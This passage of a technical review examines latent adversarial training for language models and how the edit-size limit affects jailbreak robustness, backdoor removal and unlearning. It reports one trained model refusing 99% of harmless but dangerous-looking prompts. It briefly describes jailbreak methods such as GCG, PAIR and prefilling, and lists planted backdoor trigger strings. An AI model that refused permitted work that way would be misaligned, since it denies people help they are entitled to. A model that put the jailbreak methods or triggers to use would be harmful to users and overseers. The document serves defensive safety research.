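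Some settings further entrenched the trojans, making the nonsensical sentences more likely after their trigger words. This happened with latent edits, input edits and random edits, so an overly strong adversary can't be the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues attribute the entrenchment to certain configurations and stopping times.

These comparisons show that LAT can work well at some edit sizes, but they show little about how size affects the results. A frontier includes only the best versions, so it leaves out those trained with a badly chosen ε. The researchers also searched for the best layer to edit, which gave LAT one more setting to tune than input edits had. They found LAT less predictable than input edits and said it took more effort to configure.

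### Targeted edits at four layers

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the size of the edits as influential, but they don't print the limits they settled on for their four layers.

For jailbreaks, they started from refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals over harmful answers, and added edits to the token embeddings and the four layers. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The first six rows show how often attacks succeeded, according to the automatic grader StrongReject.

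| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

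In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request until it works. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings of tokens that make the model comply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. With a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

Prefilling remained the most successful attack, perhaps because it works through the reply's tokens, which the adversary never edits. The study didn't test this explanation.

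Attack success fell overall, but so did the MMLU score, by 2.5 points. The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. With the HarmBench grader, PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 model 54% of the time instead of 8.9%. The comparisons between training methods changed little.

The Llama-3 comparison doesn't separate the effects of the latent edits from those of the embedding edits, but the Llama-2-7B-chat experiments include a model trained with embedding edits alone. Adding the latent edits gave the best average robustness and raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.4% to 96.2%. Both methods used about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2, an older defence that searches for adversarial text during training, used more than 6,500 times as much.

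Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted adversary, the kind Jermyn described, which only tries to stop the model from refusing. Training against it harmed general performance less than training against the targeted one. The resulting robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, so an untargeted adversary can teach a model something useful, but it was much worse against prefilled answers and GCG. The weaker results fit the idea that the adversary uses part of its allowed edit size to garble the text instead of making the model comply, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't report what the edited models wrote.

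### Removing backdoors and dangerous knowledge

To test backdoor removal, the researchers took five language models in which another team had planted secret trigger words that make the models answer harmful requests helpfully. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two replies, and then repeated the training with latent edits from an adversary that tried to reverse the preference. The training data contained harmful text but not the triggers.

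The table shows the average score that a safety model gave to replies when the trigger was present. Higher scores are safer.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |

DPO alone strengthened the fifth backdoor, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", and left the score at −12.71. In a further test, the researchers added guesses at the triggers to the training prompts. The score for this backdoor was then 2.43 with LAT and −12.74 without it.

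LAT clearly weakened the backdoors but did not fully remove them. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the score was 3.95 without the trigger and about zero with it. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point. The largest drop was 2.3 points, for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" when training included the guessed triggers.

Without the values of ε, readers can't tell from these results whether the edits were small compared with the change the trigger causes.

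LAT also helped the model Zephyr-7B forget dangerous knowledge. One unlearning method trains the model away from a collection of biology and cybersecurity texts. This method alone reduced the model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent edits reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model also scored slightly higher on AGIEval, a benchmark of general ability, with LAT than without it.

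Retraining on just two of the forgotten texts for up to 20 steps closed 74.7% of the gap in knowledge between the unlearned model and the original when unlearning had not included LAT, and 59.9% when it had. Both figures are averages over two unlearning methods.

### Limits used in newer work

Two studies from 2026 give a fixed L2 limit of 6. The table sets them beside Elimadi's relative limit.

| Study | Models | Limit | Where the adversary edits | Steps per edit |
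|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct | L2 of 6 | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 16 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | L2 of 6 | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 16 |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length | Embeddings | 10 |

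Both studies that use a limit of 6 also use 16 adversary steps, four model updates per batch, and an adapter of the same size on the same weight matrices. These settings look like a shared recipe, so the two limits are not independent evidence that 6 is a good choice.

The two limits may not allow equally strong edits either, because activations have much larger norms in some models than in others. Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models. Layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Neither study specifies whether its limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt.

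The sparse-autoencoder study used LAT as a baseline for a new defence that steers activations while the model runs. On three of the four models, LAT reached a higher maximum safety score than the new defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT did considerably more damage to general usefulness. Using one ε for all four models may have contributed to this difference, but many other factors may have too, and the study didn't vary ε.

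*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes an adversary that makes edits of limited size at a single chosen layer to try to get the model to reveal sensitive information. Its developers tuned their settings with an extensive grid search. Theory gives little guidance on these settings, and the 2024 researchers also chose theirs by trial and error.

### A limit the adversary may never reach

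The sparse-autoencoder study gives a learning rate of 0.001 for the adversary. With only 16 steps, the edits may stay far below the limit. What they can reach depends on the update rule, which the description doesn't specify:

- If each step moves the whole edit by a length of 0.001, an edit that starts at zero can't get longer than 0.016. Reaching 6 would take 6,000 steps.
- If each step moves every entry by about 0.001, as sign-based steps do and the popular optimiser Adam does approximately, each entry can move by 0.016. One token's edit in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 entries per token, can then reach a length of about 1.02.
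- If the step is 0.001 times the raw gradient, the length depends on how large the gradients are.

Under the second rule, the number and size of the steps would limit each token's edit to around 1, so a limit of 6 for each token would never take effect. A single limit of 6 for the whole prompt would matter only for prompts of more than about 34 tokens.

A published ε may therefore overstate the size of the edits. A developer who copied the limit of 6 but took larger steps could create a much stronger adversary than the original. Reporting the average length of the finished edits would solve this by showing whether the adversary reached the limit.

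### Attack success as the limit grows

The most direct evidence about edit size comes from the July 2026 personality study, which presents Latent Personality Alignment (LPA). LPA trains a model on only 66 statements, such as "I insult people", none of which mentions a harmful request. After 30 training steps, Qwen3-8B almost never complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, with or without a jailbreak.

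As the researchers raised the limit ε, the attack success rate after training fell steadily, with most of the drop coming by ε = 1. They used ε = 6 in all their main experiments. They think the exact value matters little in that range, so they kept it for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B without retuning. On Mistral, eight training steps cut the success rate of GCG from 78% to 3% and that of plain harmful requests from 79% to 33%.

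Giving the adversary more freedom never made the model easier to attack. For several reasons, we can infer little from this about Jermyn's claim, even though it seems to count against worries about large edits.

The plateau may come from the adversary's small step size instead of the model. As in the second case above, LPA uses 16 steps per edit and Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries per token. If the adversary also moves each entry by about 0.001 per step, a token's edit can't get much longer than 1. Raising a per-token limit from 1 to 6 would then change almost nothing, and the curve would flatten where the researchers saw it flatten. The study doesn't give the step size, so this is only a possibility. Repeating the ablation with larger steps would show whether this is the cause.

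LPA also makes it unusually easy for the model to withstand large edits. In the main version, the correct reply to every statement is "I do not agree with this statement". A model that always gave this reply could keep its loss low under nearly any edit to the prompt, just like one that always refuses. Jermyn's argument applies only when the right answer depends on the prompt.

Another version of LPA comes closer to such a task. It mixes positive and negative statements, so the model must distinguish between them before it can agree or disagree. This version reached similar attack success rates but lost much more general ability. A strong adversary could have caused this loss by making the two kinds of statement indistinguishable. The researchers instead attribute it to learning to agree with good traits, which they say interferes with more of the model than learning to reject bad ones. Training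 the mixed version at several values of ε would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

Attack success is a poor measure of damage, because a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish also gives no harmful answers. In the LPA experiments, for example, attack success still eventually fell to a low level when the researchers shuffled the correct replies at random among the statements or reversed them all. The models had learned no sensible personality, and their general ability had collapsed.

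A falling attack success rate can't show on its own that training with a larger edit limit, ε, teaches the model anything useful. The LPA researchers stopped training after 30 steps because the model began to lose general ability after that. A larger ε might make this loss begin earlier. If so, its benefit would look smaller when comparing models with equal general ability than when comparing models trained for the same number of steps.

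They also tested their models on 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about chemistry or computer security. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, and the LPA model refused 66%. A model they trained with standard targeted LAT to a similar level of safety refused 99%.

That is close to refusing every prompt, which is the simplest way to resist every edit. The LAT model had also trained on about 165,000 harmless prompts, so ordinary harmless examples did not prevent these refusals. Those examples may have been too easy to tell apart from harmful requests. The Llama-3 model of Sheshadri and colleagues complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful training requests in style. The LPA researchers instead used a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and the studies also used different models.

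It is unknown whether a smaller ε would have reduced the refusals. A useful ablation would measure attack success, unnecessary refusals and general ability at each value of ε.

### Which layers to edit

In other LPA experiments, the adversary edited one layer at a time. Attack success fell most when the adversary edited a layer from 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B's 36. Editing only the embeddings or only the final layers reduced it much less. Editing the embeddings and four layers together lowered attack success to any given rate in fewer training steps than editing any single layer.

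They suggest that the middle layers hold the abstract ideas that matter for personality. By then the model's processing has moved beyond the prompt's particular words but hasn't yet determined the reply.

The weak results for the final layers agree with Jermyn's advice not to let the Surgeon edit them. But if ε was the same at every layer, the comparison can't separate the effect of an edit's location from the effect of its size relative to the vector. Vectors in the final layers are often long, so an edit of length 6 may barely change their direction. Embeddings are often short, and if they are shorter than 6, the adversary can replace them entirely.

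Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling ε to the activations' length. Their best layer in DeBERTa, the third of 24, is earlier relative to the model's depth than the best layers for LPA. The task and the kind of model also differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Training with very large limits or none

Sheshadri and colleagues report that unlearning with representation misdirection failed when the adversary edited activations two layers before the target layer. This is the closest thing to a training failure caused by large edits. The model had to produce a random vector of length 6.5, so an edit of length 6 at each token would have been almost as long as that vector.

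This fits Jermyn's description of an adversary with too much freedom, since the model could no longer learn the intended behaviour. But it doesn't confirm his explanation of why that happens, because the adversary was trying to bring the dangerous text back, and the researchers don't say that it broke the model's output. They also don't report the values of ε at which training failed and succeeded.

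They mention another possible symptom of extreme values, which is that handling NaNs was key to stable training. NaNs can come from an activation that overflows its number format, but their training objective has another possible source. The adversary's loss includes the term

−log(1 − P)

where P is the probability of the refusal. A model that is very sure of refusing has a P close to 1. In bfloat16, any value above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so the term becomes the logarithm of zero and the loss becomes infinite. The gradient can then turn into NaN before the adversary has made any edit at all. Careful code can avoid this, and the paper doesn't say what caused the NaNs.

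None of the studies by Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues, or the LPA study reports a run without a limit on the size of edits. Casper and colleagues suggested training language models never to produce certain harmful strings, even against a "weakly-restricted" adversary, but left this to future work. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated how much loss is unavoidable under a given limit on edits to images. This is evidence for the general principle, but it doesn't involve an extreme value inside a language model.

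A direct test of Jermyn's claim would train copies of one language model that differ only in ε, from well below the length of its activations to far above it, and include a copy with no limit. The adversary would need enough steps of sufficient size to make very large edits. With steps of 0.001 per entry, pushing one activation to 10⁹ would take a trillion steps, so deleting the limit from an existing program might change nothing. Running both untargeted and targeted adversaries would also be worthwhile.

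Jermyn suggested loosening the limit gradually, but the same three papers report no run that does this. Casper and colleagues used several values of ε, but in separate runs. Elimadi's limit can change during training, but not in response to the model's robustness.

A fair test of gradual loosening would compare it with a limit fixed at the same final value, using the same amount of training. If the adversary always won from the start under the fixed limit, but the model trained with gradual loosening ended up robust to edits of that size, the schedule would explain the difference. If both failed at about the same ε, the size of the limit would be the more likely cause.
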